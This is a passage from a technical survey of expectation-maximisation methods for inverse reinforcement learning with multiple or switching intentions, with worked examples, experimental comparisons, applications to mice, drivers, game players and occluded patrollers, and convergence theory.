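| After two iterations | 0.85, 0.25 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −22.47 |

The estimates converge very close to 0.85 and 0.25, the frequencies in the first and second pairs of people. The rewards of L are then 1.73 and −1.10. The log-likelihood of the single reward is −27.53, so the record is about 150 times as probable under the mixture as under the single reward.

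Responsibilities must add up to 1, so they don't measure how well any intention fits. A fifth person who picked L five times, an even split, would get responsibilities of 0.13 and 0.87 for these two intentions, although neither resembles that person's choices.

### Two experts and five clusters

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles. One simulated expert walked to the goal and avoided the puddles, while the other ignored them. The researchers supplied five trajectories from the first expert and seven from the second, all without labels. They allowed five intentions and ran ten EM iterations.

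The result was two distinct policies and three copies. Duplicate clusters can also signal a problem, as a later section explains. Trajectories that clearly came from one expert went to the right cluster, while ambiguous ones were divided between clusters. After the first iteration, for example, the algorithm gave one path by the expert who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of belonging to the other expert. The test was small, and the researchers matched the clusters to the experts by hand.

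### Acting on a new trajectory

After clustering, an assistant may see a short trajectory from someone new and have to act on that person's behalf. Bayes' rule again gives the probability of each intention, with the fitted shares as the prior. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then average the rewards:

r′(s, a) = Σ_k P(θ_k | new trajectory) r_k(s, a)

This works because a policy's value is linear in the reward. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times how often the policy takes that action in that state. A policy's expected value over the uncertain intentions therefore equals its value under the reward averaged over those intentions, so the assistant has to solve only one planning problem.

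To predict which route a driver will take, one should average the two commuters' policies, not their rewards. If the commuters are equally probable, averaging their policies gives the river road a probability of 12%. Averaging their rewards gives k = 1, the reward that described neither of them, and the river road then gets a probability of one third. That reward is still the right one for choosing a route on behalf of an unknown driver, since all three routes are equally good on average.

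The averaged reward also depends on the size of each intention's reward. In the four-person example, suppose a new person picks L once and R once. The second intention, which prefers R, then has probability 0.60. But the averaged reward of L is 0.40 × 1.73 − 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.05, so the assistant chooses L. This is correct if people with the first intention care more about the choice, but if they are only more consistent, the assistant should choose R. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward, so the log fits both explanations equally well.

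Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this procedure in a driving simulator with three lanes and an off-road lane on each side. A person imitated four styles of driver:

- "Safe" avoided both collisions and going off-road;
- "Student" avoided collisions but didn't mind going off-road;
- "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road;
- "Nasty" hit every car and didn't mind going off-road.

The recordings lasted from ten seconds to two minutes. EM ran for ten iterations with six intentions, and the test trajectory came from the Student driving style. The assistant did better with the clusters than it did by learning from the test trajectory alone or by pooling all the recordings as if they came from one driver. The comparison covers only one of the four styles, and one person produced all the data by playing roles.

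The researchers also tried all seven methods from their earlier grid comparison inside the M-step. Methods that return only a policy can also be used, with the policy replacing the reward weights. MLIRL and maximum entropy IRL worked best. EM's guarantee does not hold for methods that do not increase the weighted likelihood, although they may still find useful clusters.

Feng and colleagues found a larger difference between the two leading approaches when the rewards were neural networks. EM sorted every radar trajectory correctly with maximum likelihood in the M-step, but with maximum entropy it stopped at a poor solution and mispredicted 17% of actions. This may be partly because the two objectives differ on a finite log with random transitions, so a maximum entropy step can lower the likelihood that the E-step relies on.

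### Choosing the number of intentions

Adding an intention can't lower the highest attainable likelihood, because the new intention can always be given the same reward as an existing one. In the four-person example, the maximum is still −22.47 when three or more intentions are allowed. In larger logs, extra intentions usually raise the likelihood a little by fitting chance variation, so the likelihood alone is a poor guide to K. Feng and colleagues set K to a large number and merge rewards that lead to similar behaviour, but this leaves open how similar the behaviour must be.

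A *Dirichlet-process mixture* replaces the fixed number of groups K with a prior over all possible groupings. Given the groups of the other N − 1 trajectories, a trajectory joins a group of size n with prior probability n/(N − 1 + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(N − 1 + α). A larger α, called the concentration parameter, makes new groups more likely. With α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 5 for 100 trajectories and between 7 and 8 for 1,000.

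There are only 15 ways to group four people, so the example can be worked out exactly. If α = 1 and every value of P(L) is equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability is 47% for two intentions, 43% for three, 9% for four and less than 1% for one. Ten choices per person therefore make a common reward very unlikely, but do not establish that there are exactly two intentions.

Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, combined this prior with Bayesian IRL. Listing every grouping is impossible for larger logs, so their algorithm draws random samples from the posterior in two alternating steps:

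1. For each trajectory, propose a group from the prior, with a freshly drawn reward if the group is new. Accept the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio of the trajectory's likelihoods under the proposed and current rewards, or 1 if the ratio is higher.
2. For each group, move the reward a little way up the gradient of its log posterior and add random noise. Accept or reject the move by a similar rule.

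A new trajectory may also come from a reward that nobody in the log had. That would fit the person who picked L five times, but the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues has to divide the probability for that person's trajectory among the existing intentions.

The table gives Choi and Kim's results for a highway simulator with three driving styles and three trajectories per style. Value lost is the value of the driver's best policy minus that of the learned policy, both under the driver's true reward.

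| Method | Value lost, recorded trajectories | Value lost, new trajectories | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each trajectory | 0.52 | 0.41 | – |
| EM, up to three intentions | 4.53 | 4.14 | 2.2 |
| EM, up to six intentions | 0.89 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, flat prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, Gaussian prior on rewards | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.1 |

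EM did worst when it was given the correct number of intentions. It often merged two styles, and extra intentions made this less likely. Even with six intentions, it lost more value than the method without clustering. Choi and Kim attribute EM's losses to local optima, so the differences in the table reflect how the methods search as much as how they choose K.

Restarting EM did not solve the problem in their test on the video game *Mario Bros*. Four players with different styles each supplied three trajectories. After 100 restarts, EM still failed to group the trajectories by player, with either four or eight intentions allowed. The Dirichlet-process method found five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert player's and split the enemy killer's three trajectories between two groups.

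*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar mixture for another purpose, dividing the observations into small groups so that a much simpler reward can explain each group.

**Stochastic and Monte Carlo EM.** Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same prior in EM with neural-network rewards. The intentions share the network's first layers, and each has its own final part. An exact E-step would have to track a rapidly growing number of possible groupings, so they replaced it with random draws.

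Their stochastic EM processes one trajectory at a time and computes its responsibilities for the K existing intentions and one new candidate. It then samples one intention for the trajectory from these probabilities, deletes any intention left without trajectories and takes a gradient step on the rewards. Their Monte Carlo EM proposes an intention from the prior and accepts or rejects it by comparing likelihoods, as in the first step above. Each Monte Carlo iteration needs less computation because it doesn't evaluate every intention, but stochastic EM took less time overall.

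On three types of grid, both versions lost less value than Choi and Kim's method and EM with two, three or four linear rewards. Two of those grids had non-linear rewards, which the older methods cannot represent, so this comparison is weak evidence about the choice of K. Bighashdel and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they fixed K at two or five in their own model and varied the true number of rewards from one to six. Using too few or too many intentions increased the loss, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. The adaptive versions still needed a value for α, and the best values lay between 0.5 and 1. Lower values gave too few intentions and higher values too many.

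**Multi-task maximum entropy.** Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, group the demonstrations and learn the rewards in one optimisation problem. For each group, they look for the most random distribution of trajectories that matches the group's average features. They also look for low entropy in the groups' shares of the demonstrations. Two equal shares have an entropy of 0.69 and a single group has zero, so the objective favours fewer groups.

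They tested it on a simulated robot arm that sorts onions either by picking up and inspecting each one, which is slow but accurate, or by rolling several at once to look for blemishes. The method found two groups in most runs but only one group in a few others, which is a risk of rewarding low entropy. The rewards it learned lost less value than those learned by the Dirichlet-process method, and fixed-K EM did much worse than both.

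The sorting results were closer. Of 12 blemished onions, the demonstrator removed eight by rolling, the policy learned by multi-task maximum entropy removed six, and the policies learned by EM and the Dirichlet process removed five each. With careful inspection, the demonstrator removed four, the multi-task maximum entropy and EM policies removed three each, and the Dirichlet process policy removed two. The EM policy also discarded one good onion. Differences of one or two onions are too small to rank the methods.

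### Hidden types in econometrics

Economists face the same problem when people or firms differ in ways that the data don't include. They call an intention a *type* and the differences *unobserved heterogeneity*. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) combined EM with the Hotz–Miller approach, which estimates state values from observed choice frequencies. That approach seems to require each type's choice frequencies, which nobody observes.

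Their solution is to weight the frequencies by the responsibilities. Take the bus engines again, and suppose there are two hidden types of bus. The log has 100 months with worn engines, in which the manager replaced 20. In half of these months the buses have a responsibility of 0.9 for type 1, and the manager replaced 15 of their engines. In the other half the responsibility is 0.2, and the manager replaced five. The estimated replacement rate for type 1 is then

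(0.9 × 15 + 0.2 × 5) / (0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × 50) = 0.26

and for type 2 it is 0.12. If both types have a rate of 2% for fresh engines, a fresh engine is worth ln(0.26/0.02) = 2.58 more than a worn one for type 1 and 1.81 more for type 2. The pooled data gave 2.30 for every bus.

An earlier version of the paper, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007), sets out one iteration in four steps:

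1. Compute each type's responsibilities from the current estimates.
2. Update the types' shares.
3. Fit the reward parameters by weighted maximum likelihood, using the current choice probabilities to supply the future values.
4. Update the choice probabilities, either from the fitted model or from the weighted frequencies.

Step 3 involves no planning, whereas EM with MLIRL has to solve a planning problem for every intention at every gradient step. This saves the most computation when a few choice probabilities determine the difference between two actions' future values. The engine-replacement problem has this property because replacing an engine makes its history irrelevant. Arcidiacono and Miller show that other problems have it too. For example, a woman's future earnings may depend on her total work experience and on whether she worked last year. If she works this year and takes the next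 two off, she ends up in the same position as if she had worked only in the second year, so the values of everything after the third year cancel when the two choices are compared.

When the log starts partway through a bus's history, a high mileage in the first recorded month makes it more likely that the bus is of a type that the manager replaces late. The mixture model above does not use this evidence, because it gives every trajectory the same prior shares. The *Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity”* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) makes the prior probability of each type depend on the first recorded mileage and on a permanent observed characteristic of the bus. In its simulations, every bus starts at zero mileage and runs for 30 periods, but the estimator uses only the last 20.

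Arcidiacono and Miller report that their algorithms performed well in simulations on both computing time and precision. The 2007 simulations also showed little loss of precision compared with full maximum likelihood. The bus simulations used a stricter stopping rule than the ten iterations of the 2011 clustering experiments. EM stopped only when log-likelihoods 25 iterations apart differed by less than 10⁻⁷, twice in a row.

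Updating the choice probabilities between steps changes the function EM is maximising, so the usual guarantee that the likelihood never falls may no longer hold. The procedure can also have several fixed points. Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the fixed point with the highest likelihood converges to the true parameters as the number of people or buses grows, provided the model is identified. The proof doesn't ensure that a particular run will find that fixed point.

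## Expectation-maximisation for changing goals and missing observations

The mixture model assumes that a demonstrator keeps the same intention throughout a trajectory, but people and animals often change intentions partway through. For example, a mouse may run to a water spout, drink, and then explore. EM can handle such trajectories if the hidden variable is the intention at each step instead of a single intention for the whole trajectory.

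### A hidden chain of intentions

The usual model is a *hidden Markov chain*. The demonstrator starts with intention k with probability ρ_k and moves from intention i to intention j between steps with probability Λ_ij. While holding intention k, the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann policy π_k for that intention's reward.

The likelihood sums over every possible sequence of intentions. With three intentions and 500 steps there are about 10²³⁸ sequences, too many to list. The *forward–backward* algorithm gets the same sum from two passes along the trajectory. The forward pass computes the joint probability of the actions up to step t and of having intention k at that step:

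f_1(k) = ρ_k π_k(a_1 | s_1)

f_t(k) = π_k(a_t | s_t) Σ_i f_t−1(i) Λ_ik

The backward pass starts from b_T(k) = 1 at the last step and computes the probability of all later actions, given intention k at step t:

b_t(k) = Σ_j Λ_kj π_j(a_t+1 | s_t+1) b_t+1(j)

The responsibility of intention k for step t is then

z_t(k) = f_t(k) b_t(k) / Σ_j f_t(j) b_t(j)

Suppose someone chooses L, L, R, R. They choose L with probability 0.8 under an intention that favours L, and with probability 0.2 under one that favours R. The two intentions are equally likely at the start, and the chance of switching intention between steps is 0.1.

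| Step | Choice | Forward (favours L, favours R) | Backward (favours L, favours R) | Responsibility of the intention favouring L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 0.400, 0.100 | 0.087, 0.105 | 0.77 |
| 2 | L | 0.296, 0.026 | 0.106, 0.538 | 0.69 |
| 3 | R | 0.054, 0.042 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.31 |
| 4 | R | 0.011, 0.035 | 1, 1 | 0.23 |

The third choice shows why the backward pass is needed. After L, L, R, the forward values alone give a probability of 0.56 that the person still favours L, since the R could be a slip. The fourth choice, another R, lowers this probability to 0.31, whereas an L would have raised it to 0.78.

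The M-step refits each reward by weighted maximum likelihood, as in the mixture model, but with a separate weight for every step. Here the intention favouring L gets a new P(L) of (0.77 + 0.69)/2.00 = 0.73. The new switching probability from i to j is the expected number of switches from i to j, divided by the expected number of steps spent in i before the last step. The expected number of switches is the sum over t of

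f_t−1(i) Λ_ij π_j(a_t | s_t) b_t(j) / P(trajectory)

In the example, the expected number of switches from favouring L to favouring R is 0.58 and the expected time spent favouring L is 1.77 steps, so the estimated switching probability rises from 0.10 to 0.33. Four choices are far too few to estimate this probability well, but the calculation is the same for a long log.

If switching is impossible, Λ_ii = 1 and the responsibilities are the same at every step of a trajectory, so the model is the mixture from the previous section. For L, L, R, R, each intention has a responsibility of 0.5 at every step. Refitting then sets both values of P(L) to 0.5, and the fitted model does not represent the change of goal.

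Each policy π_k comes from planning as though intention k will last forever. A thirsty mouse in this model never takes into account that it will soon want to go home. If the real mouse does, the fitted reward for thirst will partly reflect its desire to go home.

### What makes an intention change

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) lets the switching probabilities depend on the state. Its motivating example is a driver who sets out for a food centre by the highway and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. A logistic model predicts switches from features of the state, such as the presence of a barrier, so it can also predict them in states that no demonstrator visited. The M-step uses the MLIRL gradient.

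*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) for animal behaviour. HIQL uses the plain chain described above, with the same switching probabilities in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) restored the dependence on the state and also let the reward depend on earlier states. Its method, SWIRL, includes the other two as special cases.

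A chain does not track how long an intention has lasted, so it represents tiredness or growing frustration poorly. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the chain with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step, the network outputs a probability for every intention. Multiplying each probability by that of the recorded action under the same intention, then rescaling, gives the responsibility. The method, PRISM, therefore needs no backward pass.

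All the studies except the taxi study used Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 nodes and one water port. The table covers only the thirsty mice.

| Method | Real data | Intentions | Main baselines | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 59 taxi trips in Singapore | 2 | EM clustering with MLIRL | Higher than the baseline, but not held out |
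| Zhu and colleagues | 200 short maze trajectories | 2 | A reward that varies smoothly over time | Higher than the baseline on the held-out 20% |
| Ke and colleagues | 238 maze trajectories of 500 steps | 3 | A single reward; HIQL; state-dependent switching without history | Highest with both state and history; −0.73 in the PRISM comparison |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same 238 trajectories | 3 | SWIRL; a single reward | −0.65 held out |

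Nguyen and colleagues scored their method on all the available taxi trajectories, including those used for training. Clustering is a special case of their model, so allowing switching cannot lower the best attainable likelihood on the training data. Their simulations are better evidence. In a five-by-five grid where barriers sometimes made the agent turn back, they removed every trajectory that passed through one particular barrier from the training data. The estimated switching probabilities still came close to the true ones, even at that barrier.

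For the taxis, one learned reward heavily penalised distance from the destination, which the researchers interpreted as an intention to drive there directly. The other favoured two roads, which they interpreted as an intention to take a detour. Drivers with the detour intention were likely to switch to the direct one when their speed was high. The researchers chose two intentions because, with three, two of the rewards were similar. But speed also depends on the road, so some of these switches may reflect road features that the reward left out.

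**Mice and smooth rewards.** Zhu and colleagues concluded from their comparison that animals switch goals abruptly instead of drifting between them. But they ran HIQL from ten random starts in each test and kept the start with the highest likelihood on the test data, which inflates its scores. In their simulated grid, HIQL with one intention already beat the smooth-reward method with one intention, so the way goals change does not explain all of HIQL's advantage there. For the intention of reaching the goal, the smooth-reward method's best setting had a smaller error in state values than HIQL (2.97 against 5.58), though it did badly on the intention of giving up.

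PRISM's likelihood is harder to interpret because, in the maze, the recurrent network's input at each step includes the action whose probability the model reports. Suppose someone picks L or R by tossing a fair coin. No forecast of these choices can average a log-likelihood better than −0.69 per choice. But suppose the model has two intentions, one that picks L 99% of the time and one that picks R 99% of the time. A network that receives the current choice as input can put all its weight on the matching intention, so every choice scores −0.01. New data would not expose this, because the network would also receive each new choice as input.

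If Sheng and colleagues scored the held-out trajectories with the network as they describe it, the scores of −0.65 and −0.73 are not comparable, because SWIRL's switching probabilities don't depend on the current action. The same problem could help explain why PRISM's score improves as intentions are added, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six. With a Transformer in place of the recurrent network, three intentions scored −0.87, no better than one. In a fair comparison, the network's input would end with the current state and the previous action.

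Measuring the learned policies against the true rewards in their simulated grid avoids this problem. A hidden counter in the grid made the agent more likely to give up each time it met a barrier, which a chain with fixed switching probabilities cannot represent. PRISM's error in state values was 2.40 for the intention of reaching the goal and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for HIQL. A single reward had errors of 2.06 and 6.74, the lowest of the three for reaching the goal and the highest for giving up.

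Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of videos of people operating a robot arm by remote control. They grouped the video frames into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments matched recognisable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. The likelihood kept rising up to six intentions, the most they tried, but they chose four because the extra segments were too short to interpret.

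### Switching rewards or switching habits

HIQL and PRISM compute their rewards with *inverse action-value iteration*, which, like GenPQR, fits the policy first and then works out a reward. The fitted policy is the table of observed action frequencies, weighted by the responsibilities. The transition probabilities and the discount factor affect the reward but not the fitted policy.

A hidden Markov model that counted actions under each intention, without planning or rewards, would therefore predict the recorded behaviour as well as HIQL, apart from differences in how the two treat actions missing from the log. HIQL's held-out likelihood is evidence that the mice switched between several habits, but not that they were pursuing the rewards the method returned.

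Ke and colleagues made almost this comparison on a second set of recordings, of mice wandering around an empty arena. Software had divided the videos into "syllables" such as grooming, sniffing or pausing. The state was the current syllable and the action was the next one. With nine syllables and 159 trajectories of 300 steps, every version of SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better than hidden Markov models that fit the sequence of syllables without a reward. But when each pair of syllables has its own reward, the reward does not restrict the policy, so the advantage over a model with the same switching rules must come from how the training generalises.

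A model whose switching rule is too simple can also predict behaviour better than a single-reward model and still recover the wrong rewards. Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternated between going home and visiting a water port, which gave a reward only once per visit. All four versions of SWIRL had a higher held-out likelihood than a single-reward model, but only the version with both state-dependent switching and a history-dependent reward recovered the rewards accurately. The versions without state-dependent switching also identified the active intention less accurately.

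### Checks against something other than fit

In the maze, the evidence for the named intentions is mostly that they make sense. Zhu and colleagues called their two intentions "thirsty" and "tired" because one policy led to the water port and the other to the entrance. Ke and colleagues found water, home and exploration intentions, and visits to the water port came near the end of the water segments even though they had not given the model the port's location. But the trajectories include those visits, so any model that divides trajectories by destination should find something similar.

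The number of intentions depends on the analyst's choices as well as the mice's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter, and chose two intentions for short trajectories that earlier researchers had grouped by similarity. Ke and colleagues chose three for longer, less selected trajectories. The likelihood of their model levelled off only after four intentions, but the fourth mainly split exploration into two similar parts.

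*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, the study that produced the recordings, provides an external benchmark for prediction. Its best models of the animals' choices left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, or a log-likelihood of −0.86. The scores of SWIRL and PRISM look better, but they average over all recorded steps, including dead ends where the mouse can only turn back. Scoring the methods on the choice points alone would make the comparison meaningful.

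Zhu and colleagues made a partial check in another experiment, where nine mice chose between two spouts and the spout with water changed from time to time. They used three intentions, although BIC also supported two. The mice chose correctly on 86% of the trials assigned to "exploitation", 64% of those assigned to "disengaged" and 56% of those assigned to "exploration". This check is less independent than it appears, because the exploitation policy repeats a choice that produced water and switches after one that did not. That is the best strategy in this task, so a high success rate follows almost automatically.

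Ke and colleagues also compared their inferred rewards with dopamine levels, which the model had not used. These levels came from the arena recordings and were measured in a part of the brain involved in learning from reward. For the five intentions, the correlations between inferred reward and average dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Even the highest correlation leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Because of potential shaping, the correlation also depends on which of the equally well-fitting rewards the algorithm returned. A stronger test would fix the potential before looking at the dopamine data, and compare the resulting correlation with the one for simple transition frequencies.

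Dopamine responses to the same behaviour also vary from one occasion to the next. For this reason, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) models the reward as random and infers its whole distribution. Some of the variation that a switching model attributes to changing goals could be randomness in the reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead fits recurring patterns of behaviour first and then calculates a time-varying reward from them. Its experiments start with simulations in which the true rewards are known, then move to mice.

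*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied HIQL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, players decide how much money to put into a shared pot, which benefits the group but costs the contributor. The state was the other players' average contribution. The researchers chose two intentions, which they interpreted as cooperating and defecting. Moving from one intention to two raised the held-out log-likelihood by 0.66, but it also raised BIC by 75.2. Lower BIC is better, so BIC alone would have favoured a single intention.

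Their main finding is a group of "Switchers", 21.4% of the participants, who changed intention between rounds 39–48% of the time. Earlier studies had often put such people in a residual category, such as "confused". But the closer the switching probability is to one half, the less the hidden intention explains. At exactly one half, the intention in each round is independent of the one before, and the observed choices have the same probability as under a single policy that averages those of the two intentions. For example, if cooperators contribute 90% of the time and defectors 10%, a Switcher with a switching probability of one half is indistinguishable from someone who contributes at random half the time. At a switching probability of 45%, the correlation between intentions in successive rounds is only 0.1.

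The share of Switchers fell from 41% in games of seven rounds to 34% in games of ten, 10% in games of twenty and none in games of thirty. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and settle down with experience. People who were confused about the rules at first would also settle down, so the trend can't be used to tell which interpretation is right.

### A patroller who goes out of view

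EM can also fill in missing states and actions. In Bogert and Doshi's work, a robot watches a patroller but can see only part of the route. Researchers call the states it cannot see *occluded*. According to Arora and Doshi, the robot's goal is to learn the patrollers' preferences and route and then get through the perimeter.

Suppose the patroller chooses one of three routes on each round: a hall with one door to check, a loading bay with two or a storeroom with three. The only feature is the number of doors, with weight w, and β = 1. The robot can see the hall but not the other two. In 100 rounds, it sees the patroller in the hall 50 times and not at all in the other 50.

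If the robot leaves out the rounds it missed, the patroller seems to choose the hall every time. The fitted w then falls without limit, as if the patroller would do anything to avoid an extra door. The visible rounds are a biased sample of the patroller's behaviour, because whether the robot sees a round depends on the patroller's choice, and more rounds would not remove this bias.

According to *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bogert and Doshi's earlier method matches features only over visible states, in both the model and the record, which removes the unfair comparison. The 50 sightings then constrain how often the model chooses the hall, but not how it divides the remaining rounds between the bay and the storeroom. The method places no constraint on features that occur only out of view.

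### Filling the gaps and refitting

Their later method, which *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) calls HiddenDataEM, completes the record instead. Let Y be the visible part of a trajectory and H one possible way to fill in the rest. EM alternates between two steps:

1. **E-step.** With the current weights θ, compute the probability P(H | Y, θ) of every completion. Average the trajectory's feature totals over the completions, using these probabilities as weights.
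2. **M-step.** Fit new weights by maximum entropy IRL, with the averaged totals in place of fully observed ones.

In the example, a completion has to be the bay or the storeroom, because the robot would have seen the patroller in the hall. At w = 0 the two are equally probable, so the 50 missing rounds count as 25 of each, and the completed record averages 1.75 doors per round. The M-step sets w to −0.38, where the model also averages 1.75 doors. The bay is now more probable than the storeroom, so the completed average falls to 1.70 and the next estimate is −0.46. The estimates converge to −0.48, where the model assigns probabilities of 50% to the hall, 31% to the bay and 19% to the storeroom.

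The robot never observed how the patroller divides its time between the bay and the storeroom. The 31% and 19% come from the assumption that a door has the same weight everywhere. If the patroller likes the storeroom because it is warm, the completed record will still show the patroller there on 19% of rounds, and nothing in the visible data will contradict this.

Longer trajectories give more evidence about the gaps. If a patroller disappears behind one wall and reappears from behind a second wall six steps later, it must have taken a six-step path between them. The robot can also rule out any path that crosses an area it can see. The probability of each remaining path is proportional to the product of its action and transition probabilities.

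The completions depend on θ, so changing the weights changes both sides of the feature-matching condition. Maximum entropy IRL solves a convex problem when the record is complete, but this problem is not convex, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the result of EM as locally optimal. When no data are missing, the E-step is unnecessary and the method reduces to ordinary maximum entropy IRL.

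### Sampling the missing steps

With four possible moves at each step, a gap of ten steps can be filled in about a million ways. For a single patroller, the forward–backward algorithm can avoid listing them all, with the patroller's position as the hidden state instead of the intention. When several patrollers affect each other's movements, this takes much more computation because the hidden state must include all their positions. Two patrollers with 100 possible positions each have 10,000 joint positions, and three have a million.

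The E-step can then use a random sample of completions. *Gibbs sampling* starts with any possible completion and repeatedly redraws one missing step, with probabilities that depend on the current values of the steps around it. After many rounds, each completion appears about as often as its probability P(H | Y, θ), so the plain average of the sampled feature totals approximates the exact weighted average.

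Consecutive samples differ in only one step, so they carry less information than independent ones. A sampler that redraws one step at a time can also get stuck. If a patroller could have gone around either side of a building, changing a single position would break the path, so the sampler has to redraw several steps together to move from one side to the other. Sampling errors can also cause an iteration to lower the likelihood, which exact EM never does.

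### What the occlusion experiments tested

The patrol task tests whether the robot can predict where the patrollers will be well enough to slip past them, not whether the learned weights match the patrollers' own.

Camera observations can also be noisy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a 2012 method by Kitani and colleagues that adds the probabilities of the sensor readings to the maximum entropy model. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) addresses both noise and occlusion. In its main test, a robot learns to sort onions by watching a worker on a processing line, where other workers can block the camera and a blemished onion can look like a good one. The method assumes that the rate of each kind of sensor error is known. It searches for the reward with the highest posterior probability after summing over the possible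 true states and actions.

In the experiments, the new method learned much more accurately than EM and ran much faster. It was also the first to handle occlusion and noisy readings together, so part of its gain in accuracy may come from its model of sensor errors, which the EM method lacked.

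## Local optima, diverging weights and duplicate clusters

Exact EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still stop at a poor fit, return reward weights whose size depends on how long it runs, or learn two clusters for the same intention.

### Why the likelihood cannot fall

The lower bound used to derive EM implies this guarantee. *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data* (Dempster, Laird and Rubin, 1977) proves it by splitting the gain into two parts, which makes it easier to see how a shortcut can break the guarantee.

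Let Θ stand for all the shares and reward weights. For any intention k, the probability of a trajectory is the joint probability of the trajectory and k, divided by the probability of k given the trajectory. Taking logarithms, averaging over k with the current responsibilities z_ik and adding up the trajectories gives

L(Θ) = A(Θ) − B(Θ)

A(Θ) = Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log [ρ_k P(ξ_i | θ_k)]

B(Θ) = Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log P(k | ξ_i, Θ)

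If an iteration moves the parameters from Θ to Θ′, the log-likelihood changes by

[A(Θ′) − A(Θ)] + [B(Θ) − B(Θ′)]

The M-step maximises A, so the first bracket cannot be negative. The second equals −Σ_i Σ_k z_ik log(z′_ik / z_ik), where z′_ik are the responsibilities under Θ′. For each i, the average of z′_ik / z_ik, weighted by z_ik, is Σ_k z′_ik = 1. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, here log 1 = 0, so the second bracket cannot be negative either. In the first iteration on the four people with ten choices each, the log-likelihood rose by 3.25, with 2.18 from the first bracket and 1.07 from the second.

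EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop before reaching the maximum. Wu (1983), in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm*, gave conditions under which every limit of an EM run is a stationary point, where the slope of the likelihood is zero. Such a point can be a local maximum or a saddle, from which the likelihood rises in some directions and falls in others. Neath (2012), in *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, mentions published examples of both. Wu also proved that EM finds the maximum-likelihood estimate if the likelihood has a single peak and meets a smoothness condition. That result doesn't apply to models with several distinct intentions, because swapping the intentions' labels turns any peak into another of the same height.

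### Shortcuts that void the guarantee

A few gradient steps are enough for the M-step only if they do not lower A. In the algorithm as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues wrote it, each M-step restarts MLIRL from random weights, so an unfinished fit can be worse than the one it replaces. In the 8-in-10 example, a fit that had reached θ = 1.36 would fall back to 1.21 if it restarted from zero and took only ten steps. Starting from the previous weights and rejecting any update that lowers A prevents this.

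A run that raises the likelihood at every step may still never reach a maximum. Nomakuchi (2005), in *Does GEM Converge to MLE under Wu's Conditions?*, constructed a problem whose likelihood has a single peak, at zero. The run starts at 1 and always moves towards the peak, but the largest permitted step halves each time, so the run never gets below 0.5. Reward fitting can fail in the same way. If the step size in the 8-in-10 example starts at 0.1 and halves after every step, θ never passes 0.6, although the best fit is 1.386.

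In a large experiment, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (*LiMIIRL*, 2021) stopped each M-step after 50 evaluations of the objective. They argued that EM's convergence conditions still hold as long as the objective improves, but Nomakuchi's counterexample shows that improvement alone is not enough. PRISM avoids this problem for its rewards because Sheng and colleagues solve each weighted reward fit in closed form.

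The proof also assumes that the planner, even if approximate, always returns the same policy for the same weights. A fixed number of rounds of value iteration starting from zero does this, but a planner that starts from the previous values or learns from random samples may not. If it doesn't, the M-step can raise one version of the likelihood while the next E-step uses another.

**Sampled responsibilities.** If the E-step draws a fixed number of random samples, sampling error persists and the estimates keep fluctuating. Neath reviews a result by Chan and Ledolter for this case, which shows that a run with a good enough start and enough samples per iteration will very probably come close to a local maximum at some point, but the analyst cannot tell when. Fort and Moulines proved convergence for a version in which the number of samples grows and the run restarts if the estimates stray too far.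 The stochastic EM of Bighashdel and colleagues draws one intention per trajectory at every iteration, so it does not meet the requirement that the number of samples grow.

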